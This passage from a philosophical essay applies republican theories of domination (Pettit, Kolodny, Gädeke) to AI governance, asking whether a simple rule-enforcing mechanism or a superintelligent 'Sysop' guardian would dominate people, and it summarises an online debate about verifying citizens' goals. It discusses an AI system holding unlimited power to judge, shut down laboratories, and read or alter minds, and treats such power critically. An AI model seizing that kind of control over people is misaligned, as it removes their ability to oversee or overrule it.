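For Pettit, domination needs an agent that knows it has the power to interfere. Kolodny agrees that it is hard to make sense of domination without some person, group or thing that dominates. Gädeke (2019) disagrees, arguing that domination depends on social structures. On her account, a woman in a sexist society suffers from norms that she cannot shape, even when no particular man has power over her. This seems to threaten the idea of a harmless mechanism. But Gädeke also denies that the same norms dominate men, who can't control them either. So even on her account, being unable to change a rule is not enough for domination. The rule must also put some people below others.

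A mechanism that treated everyone alike might pass her test, but few rules affect everyone equally. A worldwide ban on more powerful AI, for example, would leave the countries and companies with the best permitted systems ahead, perhaps permanently.

A system can also dominate people without being very clever. Pettit's lifeguards only follow ready-made plans, yet they would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Whether a system dominates people depends on how much it has to judge. A valve that shuts when an instrument counts too many germs makes no judgment, but a system that shuts down any laboratory it considers dangerous has the unlimited power those lifeguards would have, even if people call it a mechanism.

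Participants in an online discussion debated whether an "operating system" for matter could work without being superintelligent. One thought that it need not be a powerful optimiser, meaning a system that searches widely for ways to achieve a goal. Another asked how it would then stop superhuman citizens from running private hells inside their own computers, since it would have to decide what counted as a hell and find every one despite superintelligent efforts to hide them. The first conceded that it would need enough intelligence to do that. Simple mechanisms might therefore be able to control germs, and perhaps chip manufacturing, but they could not prevent private hells, which was the job for which Yudkowsky most wanted a Sysop.

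The proponent then suggested that if someone could verify each citizen's goals, any number of verified citizens could have complete control of their own resources, unwatched. A third participant objected that any mind about as complex as a human's would need the guardian's entire conscience running inside it, ready to interfere. That participant then withdrew the word "interfere", because such a citizen would *want* to satisfy the guardian's goals along with its own, and admitted confusion about what this would feel like from the inside.

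A simple mechanism leaves people without a master but still powerless, because they can't overrule it by voting. The argument that this kind of powerlessness does no wrong is persuasive for a few plain rules that bind everyone, as long as no engineer can still change the mechanism. The verified citizens would have no outside guardian. But first, a person or machine would have to decide which goals passed the check, and the citizens would have to let that person or machine read their minds and perhaps alter them.
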